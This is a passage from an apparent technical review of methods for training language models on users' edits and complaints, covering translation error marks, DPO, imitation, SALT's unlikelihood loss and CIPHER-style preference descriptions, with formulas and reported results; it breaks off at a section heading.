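Grangier and Auli tested QuickEdit by simulating users with software that crossed out every word in a draft translation that did not appear in a human translation of the same sentence. For English to German, the drafts scored 25.2 BLEU. Translating again with the crossed-out words forbidden raised the score to 30.7, and QuickEdit raised it to 36.6.

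Those are large gains, but the simulation helped the model a lot by crossing out only words that weren't in the human translation, which revealed information about the answer. Real users would be less thorough and less consistent. With only one or two crosses per sentence, QuickEdit did only slightly better than forbidding the crossed-out words.

QuickEdit also worked without the source sentence, which is closer to the position of a chat assistant revising its own prose. One English sentence described 35 people sentenced for "drug trafficking". QuickEdit rewrote it to say they were punished for "drug-related offenses", which is still true but less specific. A model that has to avoid a word and has nothing to check the facts against can easily replace it with a vaguer one. The study did not count such cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

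### Error marks and newer language models

Modern language models can take the marks as part of their instructions. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), Berger, Riezler and colleagues used Llama 13B, an openly available model from Meta, to translate software documentation into German, and three professional translators marked the errors. The researchers then asked the model to correct its drafts, with or without the marks. Each request also included five similar sentences with their drafts and correct translations.

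Llama changed 7.3% of the words that the translators had objected to without marks, and 14.8% with them. Marks also doubled the share of unmarked words it changed, from 1.8% to 3.6%. Three of the researchers checked the 100 sentences with the most edits to marked words, and judged the edits correct 67% of the time with marks and 32% without.

The marks located errors in the draft, but Llama often got the corrections from examples in the prompt. One draft translated "environment variable", a programming term, using the German word for the natural environment. The prompt included another sentence with the same mistake, along with its correct translation, and Llama copied the right term. The method therefore combines a new mark with someone else's earlier correction.

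The marks made less difference for GPT-3.5, a stronger model. It changed 76.7% of the marked words when it wasn't given the marks and 78.4% when it was. The main benefit was that it changed fewer of the unmarked words, 13.9% instead of 15.9%.

Results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that good drafts are hard to improve this way. In Lavie and colleagues' contest, a baseline system gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, translations with error marks and asked it to fix them. On average the quality score didn't change. Another entry replaced the marked words with blanks for a language model to fill, which is close to deleting them and asking for something new. It ranked last of the eight systems and made the translations slightly worse. But better marks might have helped more, because these came from software that scored only about 12% on a measure of error detection where two humans averaged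 47%.

Explaining the fault at greater length doesn't necessarily help either. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven open models revised translations after reading an AI evaluator's comments. The drafts averaged 83.5 on an automatic quality scale. The revisions averaged 83.3 after a short comment that gave a score, the main issue and a recommendation, and 80.7 after a longer comment that added supporting detail to the same content. Like Kreutzer and colleagues' correctors, a model asked to revise a good sentence may change things that were already right.

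Some translation projects now combine marks and corrections. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional linguists highlighted each error and then corrected the translation with as few changes as possible. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes how the company Cohere trained a translation model to repair drafts with and without marked errors, using corrections by a stronger language model.

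No study appears to have repeated the 2020 comparison on a current chat assistant, with some people marking its replies and others correcting them. The closest is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews, and four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked their reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

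Human judges rated the resulting model at 1634 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, and a model trained on ordinary choices between two replies at 1465. On the usual version of that scale, the gap means judges would prefer the first model about 73% of the time. The estimate of the gap is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. Highlighting and giving reasons added only 9% to the annotators' time, because they had to read both replies carefully anyway.

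Their reasons supply some of the most important information missing from a bare deletion. The form listed 19 reasons for disliking a passage. Three concerned accuracy: a false statement, a claim credited to the wrong source, and a misrepresentation of the source. Others included wordiness, repetition and irrelevance. If Ana had ticked one of the 19 reasons, the developer would know whether to doubt the date.

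CH-Wang and colleagues also told the model to keep each rewritten passage at roughly its original length unless the feedback called for a change. That makes the model more likely to replace a disliked claim than to drop it, which suits readers who wanted a better claim rather than a shorter text. The model had the source document when it rewrote a passage that someone had marked as false. A chat assistant that had to correct the bridge's opening date from memory might well replace 1987 with another wrong year, even after being told that 1987 was wrong.

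## Training on the original and the edited reply as a pair

A developer who has stored both the draft *y* and the final version *y′* can train on them as a pair without first working out what each change meant. Misra and colleagues give a formula for each of the three uses of an edit triple described earlier: imitating the final version, preferring it to the draft, and treating edit cost as a penalty.

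### The formulas

In the formulas below, π is the model in training, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it writes the reply *y* in the context *x*. The model before this training is π₀, and it wrote the drafts.

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the final versions. Training adjusts the model to make this number as high as possible, on average over all the triples:

log π(*y′* | *x*)

The logarithm turns the product of the word probabilities into a sum, with one term for each word of the final version. The draft does not appear in the formula, and a word the user typed counts the same as one the user left in place without reading it. Ana's triple becomes a paragraph about a bridge, with no record that the draft contained a date.

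To favour the final version over the draft, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. It maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(*y′* | *x*) / π₀(*y′* | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] )

Each fraction compares a reply's current probability with its probability before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which was 0.1 or 0.5 in these experiments. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

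Before training, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. Suppose that after some training on Ana's triple, the undated paragraph is twice as likely as before and the dated paragraph is half as likely. With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and σ gives 0.53. The result would be the same if the undated paragraph became half as likely and the dated one an eighth as likely. DPO trains only for a wider gap between the two logarithms, so it can make the user's own version less probable, and the lost probability goes to other replies that may not appear in the data.

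DPO also treats deletions and corrections differently. Ben's two versions are identical up to the year, so the terms for those words cancel, and training acts mainly on the choice between 1987 and 1989. Ana's two versions diverge at the start of the sentence she deleted, so training makes the whole sentence less likely, including the harmless words "It opened in". (Word-level losses go further and treat each deleted, kept or added word separately.)

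The cost-based method has two steps. The developer first trains a predictor *f* to estimate the edit cost *c* from the context and the draft, by minimising the average of

(*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)²

For the bridge paragraph, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average cost, about 1.7 words. The predictor can also score replies that nobody has edited. In the second step, the model writes new replies, and training minimises the average of

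*f*(*x*, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The first term is the predicted cost, and the second is a penalty for departing from the original model. A predictor can be badly wrong about unfamiliar replies, so the theory replaces *f* with the highest cost that any predictor consistent with the data gives. This method uses the least information of the three because it reduces each edit to one number. A reply that leaves things out may also score well only because it gives users less to change.

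### What the theory assumes about users

Misra and colleagues judge each method by how close it comes to an ideal model, meaning one whose replies users seldom edit and that isn't too far from the original model. To get the ideal model, they multiply the original model's probability for each reply by e^(−c/β), where c is now the reply's expected edit cost, and rescale the results to add up to 1. A false date that nobody notices adds nothing to c.

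They then assume that users obey what they call the balance equation, which applies to any two replies, A and B. If the ideal model is three times as likely to write B as A, then a user who receives A must be three times as likely to turn it into B as a user who receives B is to turn it into A. Individual edits can make a reply worse, but overall they lead towards better ones. The researchers also assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best possible reply.

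How well imitation works depends on γ, because the model learns to reproduce users' edited versions of the original model's drafts. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing multiplies the gap between the drafts and the ideal by at most 1 − γ. If the gap starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap after editing is at most 0.08 when γ is 0.9 and at most 0.72 when γ is 0.1. Even unlimited data can't close the remaining gap. For example, if a user cuts a rambling last sentence from the bridge paragraph but overlooks a wrong date further up, imitation trains the model to write the wrong date.

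Half-finished edits are less of a problem for DPO because it assumes only that the final version is better than the draft. In this example, both versions contain the wrong date before they diverge, so training on the pair does not directly make the date more or less likely.

DPO needs pairs that compare the kinds of reply the trained model might end up writing, a condition called coverage. If no draft or final version contains a phrase like "the late 1980s", the data can't show whether users prefer it to an exact year. The number of triples DPO needs grows in proportion to a coefficient that is larger when coverage is worse. In theory, the cost-based method does best when imitation and DPO both face poor conditions, if the original model already writes ideal replies fairly often and edit cost is simple to predict.

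### Tests on summaries and emails

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They did not run the cost-based method because it was hard to implement, so the case for it is purely theoretical.

The model had to summarise articles or turn notes into emails. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited the drafts to fit hidden style preferences, which depended on the kind of document. One set was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A "strong" editor applied every preference each time, while a "weak" editor applied only a random selection, as a busy person might. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails with each kind of editor.

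They tested every trained model on 200 new documents, always with the strong editor, and repeated each test three times. The table gives the average edit cost, which here is the number of word changes divided by the number of words in the draft.

| Method | Summaries, trained on strong editors | Summaries, trained on weak editors | Emails, trained on strong editors | Emails, trained on weak editors |
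|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| DPO and imitation combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

Consistent with the theory, imitation reduced the amount of editing that summaries needed by over 40% when the training edits came from strong editors, and hardly at all when they came from weak ones. With weak editors, DPO did better than imitation on both tasks.

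The theory explains DPO's worst result less well. On summaries with strong editors, DPO led to a higher edit cost than no training at all (1.079 against 0.946). The edit cost of a single summary can exceed 1 only if the final version is longer than the draft, so the simulated users must have lengthened at least some of DPO's summaries. The published results don't include lengths, so it is unclear whether DPO had taught the model to write summaries that were too short.

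The DPO models also tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit, as did the models trained on the combined objective. For every method, the researchers cut off each reply once it had repeated 200 characters in a row, so the figures for DPO describe its output after this cut.

The combined method adds the imitation formula to the DPO formula, with a weight that the developer chooses. It reached 0.209 on summaries with strong editors, or about one changed word for every five in the draft. Imitation likely helped by keeping the final version probable, which DPO alone does not guarantee, though the experiment did not test this explanation. On emails with weak editors, the combined method did no better than the untrained model. The researchers suspect that they chose the weight badly, because they picked the settings that best predicted held-out edits. That test may also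 have put DPO at a disadvantage, since DPO doesn't aim to predict edits.

The last row of the table comes from keeping all three trained models and choosing between them during use. The software tries each model once, then mostly uses the one with the lowest average edit cost so far, with some allowance for models it has rarely tried. This was never the best method, but it beat the untrained model in all four columns. Its worst-case shortfall was 0.159 by Misra and colleagues' measure, practically tied with the combined method's 0.161, though they emphasise that it was the smallest.

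Small differences in the table mean little, because the untrained model scored 0.511 and 0.492 on email in what was effectively the same test run twice. The larger differences remained when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in testing. On summaries with strong editors, the combined method then scored 0.185, the untrained model 0.850 and DPO 0.965.

None of these figures measures accuracy or hedging, and the researchers did not check the summaries against the articles. A summary with neat bullet points could therefore score well even if it misreported its article.

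Edits for style can introduce errors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, whose tasks Misra and colleagues adapted, the draft described a jewel robbery that left the store owner's elderly father injured. GPT-4 rewrote this for young children as "They accidentally hurt the store owner's dear old dad". Nothing in the draft suggested an accident. GPT-4's instructions included the draft and the preferred style but not the original article, so it could not check. Imitation would train the model to produce the rewritten version, including the invented detail.

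### Imitation and unsupported facts

Jeong and colleagues did measure accuracy, in an experiment on hospital summaries that used imitation alone. Accuracy fell in all three models they trained on unfiltered edits. Qwen's drop is described above. Llama's score fell from 2.92 to 1.95 on the five-point scale, and Gemma's fell only from 2.32 to 2.14. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital stays and judged that the untrained model's summary was better supported by the patient's records in eight of them.

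The researchers had GPT-5.5 label each edit as supported or unsupported by those records, and used the labels to decide which edits to undo before training. The labels matched clinicians' judgments on only 78% of a sample of edits to Gemma's drafts, but they were good enough to help. For nine of the ten stays, the nurse practitioners rated summaries from a model trained on the supported edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's. Accuracy improved steadily as the researchers removed a larger share of the unsupported edits, and the summaries' coverage of the clinicians' content changed little.

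Training on the supported edits also made the summaries longer. Qwen's went from an average of 109 words to 220. A model trained by imitation learns to make the same kinds of changes as the edits, and the full set of simulated edits, before the researchers undid any, had expanded Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. If users mostly cut, the same method should make replies shorter. The experiment offers little evidence about hedging, because only about 1% of the simulated changes adjusted how certain a statement sounded.

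### Putting the preference into words

Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, puts a description of the user's taste in the prompt instead of retraining the model. They argue that retraining would be expensive for each user and could invalidate the developer's pre-release safety testing. The user can also read and correct the description, unlike the model's weights.

CIPHER works through these steps for each new document:

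1. It finds the most similar past documents, usually one or five, and retrieves the preference descriptions stored with them.
2. If there are several descriptions, a language model condenses them into one.
3. The language model writes the reply with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the reply. If the edit cost is below a set tolerance, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.
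5. If the edit cost is higher, the language model compares the draft with the final version, writes a short phrase to explain the changes, and stores that phrase instead.

These steps would probably lose Ben's correction. Changing one year is a one-word edit, which could easily fall below the tolerance, and CIPHER would then count the reply as a success. Even if the edit exceeded the tolerance, CIPHER's prompt covers only the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". Ana's deletion might be recorded as "prefers short paragraphs", whatever her reason.

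In the test environments, called PRELUDE, GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and played the user. The table shows the total number of tokens the simulated user changed over 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all kinds of document | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five descriptions retrieved | 32,974 | 10,058 |
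| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third on summaries and two thirds on emails. A version with a different retrieval model reduced editing on emails further, to 8,391 tokens. But the user still changed 165 tokens per summary under CIPHER, compared with about 33 when GPT-4 knew the true preference.

Using one description of the user's preferences for every document made summaries worse than no learning. In these tests the user wanted a children's story from a news article and bullet points from an encyclopedia page, so a preference learned from one could make the summary of the other worse.

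It is less clear why CIPHER did so well on emails. The documents it retrieved were of the right kind only about 25% of the time, no better than picking at random among the four kinds of email. For summaries, the figure was 76%.

The descriptions most often missed a preference for brevity, in terms such as "brief" or "short sentences", although they sometimes included "concise". This omission matters because shortening is one of the main edits people make, and a deletion gives the language model no new wording from which to infer a style.

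Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit summaries, some from CIPHER and some written with the true preference. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged and 77% of the others. However, they were following preferences that the researchers had assigned to them.

### Learning from what users write themselves

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tried to improve on CIPHER and criticized how Gao and colleagues had tested it. They objected mainly to edit distance as a measure, because two replies written to exactly the same preferences could need very different amounts of editing. Across many simulated agents, edit distance had a correlation of only −0.43 with the accuracy of the agent's information about the user's preferences. The objection also applies to Misra and colleagues' results, since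 edit cost was their only measure.

They also argued that a draft influences what the user writes. Someone who starts from a paragraph that includes a date may keep the date just because it is there. In their replacement benchmark, the simulated user and the model therefore complete each task separately, and the model learns by comparing its own text with the user's.

Their method, PROSE, writes a description of the user's style and generates a new text from it. It then compares that text with the user's and revises the description, up to five times. Finally, it splits the description into separate preferences and drops any that the user's other texts don't support.

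A language model scored the results from −2, where the text clearly contradicted the user's preferences, to +2, where it clearly followed them. Averaged over four models, CIPHER scored 0.14 and PROSE 1.07. A method equivalent to CIPHER scored 0.74 when the researchers ran it with their own improved prompts, so nearly two thirds of PROSE's gain over CIPHER came from better prompts. Showing the model examples of the user's writing instead of a description scored 1.37, higher than either method, and combining examples with PROSE scored 1.49.

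Examples had done worse than CIPHER in Gao and colleagues' tests, but the two setups differ in several ways. Here the user had written the examples independently, and the model always knew which user it was writing for.

A developer who wants this kind of data has to ask people to write without the assistant's help, whereas edit triples come free.

### Real people mostly cut

All of these methods may work less well with real users than with simulated ones. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. The task was to adapt summaries of encyclopedia articles for a particular audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers.

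The researchers compared a system that did not learn from edits with one that was given the user's last five edits as examples and one that kept a running list of written preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, both learning systems beat the first after a single edit and then stopped improving. When the users were people, the examples did not significantly improve results.

The list of preferences did seem to help, but only eight people used that system, and all eight appeared to edit by cutting sentences, with little or no rewording. The researchers suspected fatigue, partly because this system was slower to load. They did not trust the result and concluded that neither learning system had justified its extra computation.

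People's edited summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. The written preferences again failed to capture this difference in length. In one case the system correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly but didn't record by how much, and later summaries did not get shorter.

Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast. Of the remaining 46, 16 had left the first summary untouched, and the researchers excluded them too, assuming that it must have needed editing. That left 30 people, a small sample to divide among three systems. A product's developer would have recorded those 16 untouched summaries as empty edits.

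Users who only delete text also break the assumptions behind Misra and colleagues' theory. Suppose people sometimes delete the bridge's opening date but never add it to a paragraph that lacks it. The balance equation then holds only if the ideal model never writes the paragraph with the date. But the ideal model gives a nonzero probability to anything the original model might write, so the equation fails. The minimum chance of reaching the best reply, γ, also falls to zero if the best reply contains something the draft left out.

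Suppose 100 people receive the dated paragraph, 95 keep it unchanged and five delete the date. Imitation uses all 100 triples, so it would train the model to include the date about 95% of the time. DPO can't use the 95 unchanged paragraphs, so it learns only from the five pairs in which the user deleted the date. DPO's score keeps improving as the dated paragraph becomes less likely, so a small minority of users could teach the model to leave out a date that most users kept.

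## Training on the individual words deleted, kept and added

When 95 of 100 users keep the bridge's opening date and five delete it, DPO learns only from the five. A method that scores each word separately can learn from all 100 by treating every word a user leaves in place as accepted.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes such a method, developed at Abridge and called SALT, short for sequence alignment (un)likelihood training. SALT compares the draft with the final version, then makes the kept and added words more likely and the deleted words less likely.

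### Comparing the two versions

Abridge's editing software did not record keystrokes, so SALT compares the original and edited texts to find what the user changed. It uses the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, originally used to compare proteins, which lines up two sequences to match as well as possible and leaves gaps where one has something the other lacks.

In the paper's example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the user changes it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The algorithm marks "patient" and "aspirin" as kept, "takes", "one" and "daily" as deleted, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added. A replacement counts as a deletion plus an addition, so Ben's edit deletes 1987 and adds 1989.

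The algorithm compares words only by spelling, so it treats "takes" and "take" as different words and gives no special weight to "doesn't", the most important word in the new sentence. Yao and colleagues also warn that it may match the wrong words when edits are long and complicated, so that training penalises text the user didn't object to. Recording users' changes as they type would avoid these mismatches but takes more engineering.

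### Likelihood and unlikelihood

A loss is a number that training reduces. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a word, based on the context and the words before it. For a kept or added word, SALT uses the same loss as imitation, which falls as the word becomes more likely:

−log *p*

For a deleted word it uses the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from producing repetitive text. This loss falls as the word becomes less likely:

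−log(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, both losses are 0.69. At *p* = 0.9, the likelihood loss is only 0.11 and the unlikelihood loss is 2.30.

Suppose *k* users keep a word and *d* users delete it, and each user counts equally. If the model gives the word probability *p*, the total loss is −*k* log *p* − *d* log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *k*/(*k* + *d*). If 95 people keep the date and five delete it, training would settle on a probability of 0.95, so a small minority can't remove the date for everyone. But this works only if the developer also trains on the drafts that nobody edited. Without them, *k* is zero and the loss keeps falling as the date becomes less likely.

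The paper's formulas appear to contain mistakes. One applies the unlikelihood loss to added words, which would make the model less likely to produce the words the user typed, although the text describes the opposite. The appendix also gives deleted words a weight of −1, which would reverse the effect of the printed loss and make those words more likely. Developers reusing SALT should follow the description in the text.

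### A test on ten physicians' notes

Yao and colleagues trained T5-small, a small model even in 2023, to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients, using 63,000 of these conversations. Abridge used the model to draft notes for ten physicians. Doctors and scribes edited the drafts as part of their normal work, with no special instructions, and changed about 6% of the words.

Some edits turned a fragment into a checkable claim. The draft "chest pain" became "Confirms chest pain" for one patient and "Denies chest pain" for another. Another edit added the dose to "Fish oil".

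The researchers continued training the model on 1,279 short passages in 70 edited notes from seven of the physicians, and used the other 145 notes for evaluation. They compared three training methods. Imitation used only the final versions. Draft-only training raised the probability of the kept words in the model's own draft and lowered the probability of the deleted ones. The full method used both the draft and the final version.

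Ignoring very common words, they then counted how often the new notes contained words that users had deleted from, added to or kept in the old drafts. They did the same for medical concepts, such as drugs and symptoms. The table shows the results relative to imitation, which is set to 1.

| Content of the new notes | Imitation | Draft only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 1 | 0.833 | 0.946 |
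| Added words | 1 | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| Kept words | 1 | 0.977 | 1.029 |
| Deleted concepts | 1 | 0.894 | 0.990 |
| Added concepts | 1 | 0.954 | 1.068 |
| Kept concepts | 1 | 0.981 | 1.026 |

Draft-only training was the best at avoiding words users had deleted, with 17% fewer of them than imitation. But its notes also contained 18% fewer of the words users had added and 2% fewer of the words they had kept. These figures are consistent with the model avoiding its mistakes by writing less, but they don't prove it, since the researchers did not report the length of the notes or count hedges.

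Imitation trains the model to write the added words, which draft-only training never shows it. Part of the 18% gap between the two methods may therefore reflect what imitation gained. The original model's counts would show whether it does, but the published figures don't include them.

Using both versions gave a better balance. Compared with imitation, the notes contained 5% fewer of the deleted words and 3% more of the kept words. They still contained 7% fewer of the added words, although the paper states that the method increases them. But they contained 7% more of the added medical concepts, which probably matter more.

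The full method also scored slightly higher than the others on similarity to the users' versions. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, it scored 58.4, compared with 57.8 for imitation and 57.6 for draft-only training. The 95% confidence intervals for the full method and imitation overlap. Mixing some of the original training examples back in made a bigger difference, raising imitation's score from 57.8 to 59.6. It also reduced the loss of performance on the model's original task that training on the edits alone had caused.

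The best result, 60.4, came from treating the notes in those older examples as edits of the model's drafts. People had written these notes independently of the drafts, so about 46% of the words differed. To avoid penalising trivial differences such as plurals, the researchers ignored mismatches of a single token. Using that filter on real edits could remove the penalty on 1987 in Ben's correction, because he changed only one word.

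Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, imitation 0.381, and DPO 0.379 or 0.372 depending on its settings. The researchers suggest that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft, most of which the user had kept. In DPO's formula, kept words that come after the first change don't cancel out, because they follow different text in the draft and the edited version.

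However, DPO seems to have done badly here even at its own objective, which is to make the edited version more likely relative to the draft. It did so on only 48% or 53% of new examples, compared with 59% for SALT. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would perform on a larger model with better settings.

It is also unclear how well SALT itself works on larger models. With T5-large, the full method scored 63.5 on ROUGE-1, lower than imitation's 64.3. However, the edits were to T5-small's drafts, so the deleted words weren't T5-large's own mistakes. All the edited notes came from ten physicians.

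These scores also don't measure accuracy. The sentence "patient does want to take aspirin" shares five of its six words with the edited version in the paper's example but means the opposite. GPT-4 preferred the full method's notes for the ten physicians, but no human judged those notes, for privacy reasons. Two medical students instead ranked 25 notes from the original collection.

### Where the lost probability goes

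The probability that a deleted word loses has to go somewhere, and it goes mostly to whatever the model already considered likely.

To illustrate this with the bridge, suppose the model can continue the paragraph in four ways. It gives the year as 1987 with probability 0.5, gives it as 1989 with probability 0.2, writes "the late 1980s" with probability 0.2, and stops without a date with probability 0.1. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each option counts as a single word.

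A language model calculates a score for each option, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes the scores in steps of size *s*. An unlikelihood step on an option with probability *p* lowers its score by *sp* and raises the score of each other option by *spq*/(1 − *p*), where *q* is that other option's probability. A likelihood step raises the chosen option's score by *s*(1 − *p*) and lowers each other option's score by *sq*.

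| | 1987 | 1989 | "the late 1980s" | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in score from an unlikelihood step on 1987 | −0.5*s* | +0.2*s* | +0.2*s* | +0.1*s* |
| Probability afterwards, if *s* = 1 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Change in score from a likelihood step on 1989 | −0.5*s* | +0.8*s* | −0.2*s* | −0.1*s* |
| Probability afterwards, if *s* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

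Both steps lower the score of 1987 by the same amount. But the deletion raises the probability of the vague answer from 0.20 to 0.27, while the correction lowers it from 0.20 to 0.16.

SALT's full method would also train on the final version. Ana's final paragraph has no date, so the method would add a likelihood step on "no date". The two steps together raise the probability of leaving the date out from 0.10 to 0.32, and that of the vague answer only to 0.23. For Ben, they raise the probability of 1989 to 0.53 and leave the vague answer at about 0.19. In this example, a deletion encourages hedging mainly when the developer trains on the deleted words alone, but it mainly encourages omission when the developer also trains on the final version.

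The push towards vagueness is stronger when the model spreads its probability over many years. Suppose it gives 1987 a probability of 0.3, ten other years 0.03 each, "the late 1980s" 0.3 and no date 0.1. An unlikelihood step on 1987 raises the score of the vague phrase ten times as much as the score of any of the ten other years. This is sensible if 1987 was wrong, because the model gives no other year much probability, but the step is the same if 1987 was right and Ana deleted it only to save space.

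Within a sentence, the unlikelihood loss most strongly lowers the scores of the words to which the model gives the highest probability. If the model gives "in" a probability of 0.95 after "It opened", an unlikelihood step lowers that word's score by 0.95*s*, almost twice as much as for 1987. When a user deletes a whole sentence, training may therefore discourage its ordinary grammar more than its doubtful fact.

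### Learning from wrong answers

Research on mathematics suggests that training only on mistakes can work well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of 7,500 problems. Software checked the answers, and the researchers trained one version of the model only on the wrong ones. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. Training only on right answers gave 74.1%, and the best standard method that used both gave 76.6%.

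Training on wrong answers also preserved more variety. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 96.9% of them at least once, the same as before training. The version trained only on right answers solved 91.2%, because training had concentrated its probability on solutions that were already likely.

Zhu and colleagues explain the gains much as in the bridge example. When training lowers the score of a wrong word, the other words' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so a model that already favours the right answer becomes more likely to give it. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves the related result that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what one of them loses goes to the others.

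Their loss lowers the scores of ordinary grammatical words less than the unlikelihood loss does. It lowers a word's score by *sp*(1 − *p*), so the score of "in" would fall by only about 0.05*s* and that of "1987" by 0.25*s*. A developer training on whole deleted sentences would probably do better with their loss.

But the success in mathematics may not carry over to users' deletions. The software that checks maths answers marks vague ones as wrong, so if the model started to write "about 40", further training would discourage that too. Users' deletions don't provide this check, because someone who deletes "1987" may well leave "the late 1980s" alone. The software also rarely marks a right answer as wrong, whereas users delete many true claims.

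In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found large gains on multiple-choice tests, which don't offer a vague option either. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a new question, they chose the option to which the first copy gave a high probability and the second a low one. This raised accuracy from 60% to 81%, compared with 66% for the first copy alone. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred wrong answers, which suggests that the model learned to better use knowledge it already had.

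The model learned most from plausible mistakes. Wrong options from the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about compounds, worked better than answers to other questions, though even unrelated text helped. Training on right answers alone had barely reduced the probability of the plausible wrong ones. A wrong date that a user deletes is also a plausible mistake, so it could be valuable training data if the developer knew it was wrong. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further by training a model to write plausible wrong solutions to use as negative examples.

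Another method, *NFT* (2025), treats the original model's answers as a mixture of right and wrong ones. If the developer knows what share are right and learns what the wrong ones look like, they can find the right ones by subtraction. In the bridge example, if only 1987 counts as wrong, removing it leaves 1989 and "the late 1980s" with probabilities of 0.4 each and no date with 0.2. Even perfect training on that mistake would double the probability of the vague answer, "the late 1980s", because nothing in the data favours 1989 over it.

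### Finding the faulty words from a complaint

Users who complain instead of editing don't mark any words, but a model can estimate which ones they objected to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a request *x* with a reply *y*, and the user sends a follow-up message *o*.
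2. The software gives the same model the original request again, together with the follow-up message and an instruction to use it as a guide.
3. Without writing a new reply, the model calculates how likely each word of its original reply is now.
4. Training makes the words whose probability went up more likely in future, and the words whose probability went down less likely.

The score for the word in position *i* is

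log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)]

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the words before it. Suppose someone replies "That date is wrong" to the paragraph about the bridge, and this lowers the probability of 1987 from 0.5 to 0.1. The score for 1987 is then log 0.2, or about −1.6. If "opened" is as likely as before, its score is 0. The blame would fall on the year alone, which is more precise than Ana's deletion of the whole sentence.

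The researchers tested this on about 50,000 follow-up messages from 14,000 real conversations in WildChat. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, first with conversations selected because they contained feedback and then with a random sample.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
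| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest but fairly broad, which is encouraging because older OpenAI models wrote the replies that users complained about. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's score stayed at about 0.37. None of these tests measures how many claims a reply contains or how many it hedges.

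The method also quickly adapted to an individual's taste. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual replies for beginners, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. But the model that judged the replies was instructed to ignore factual accuracy, so a reply could win by leaving facts out or getting them wrong.

### Vague complaints and changes of subject

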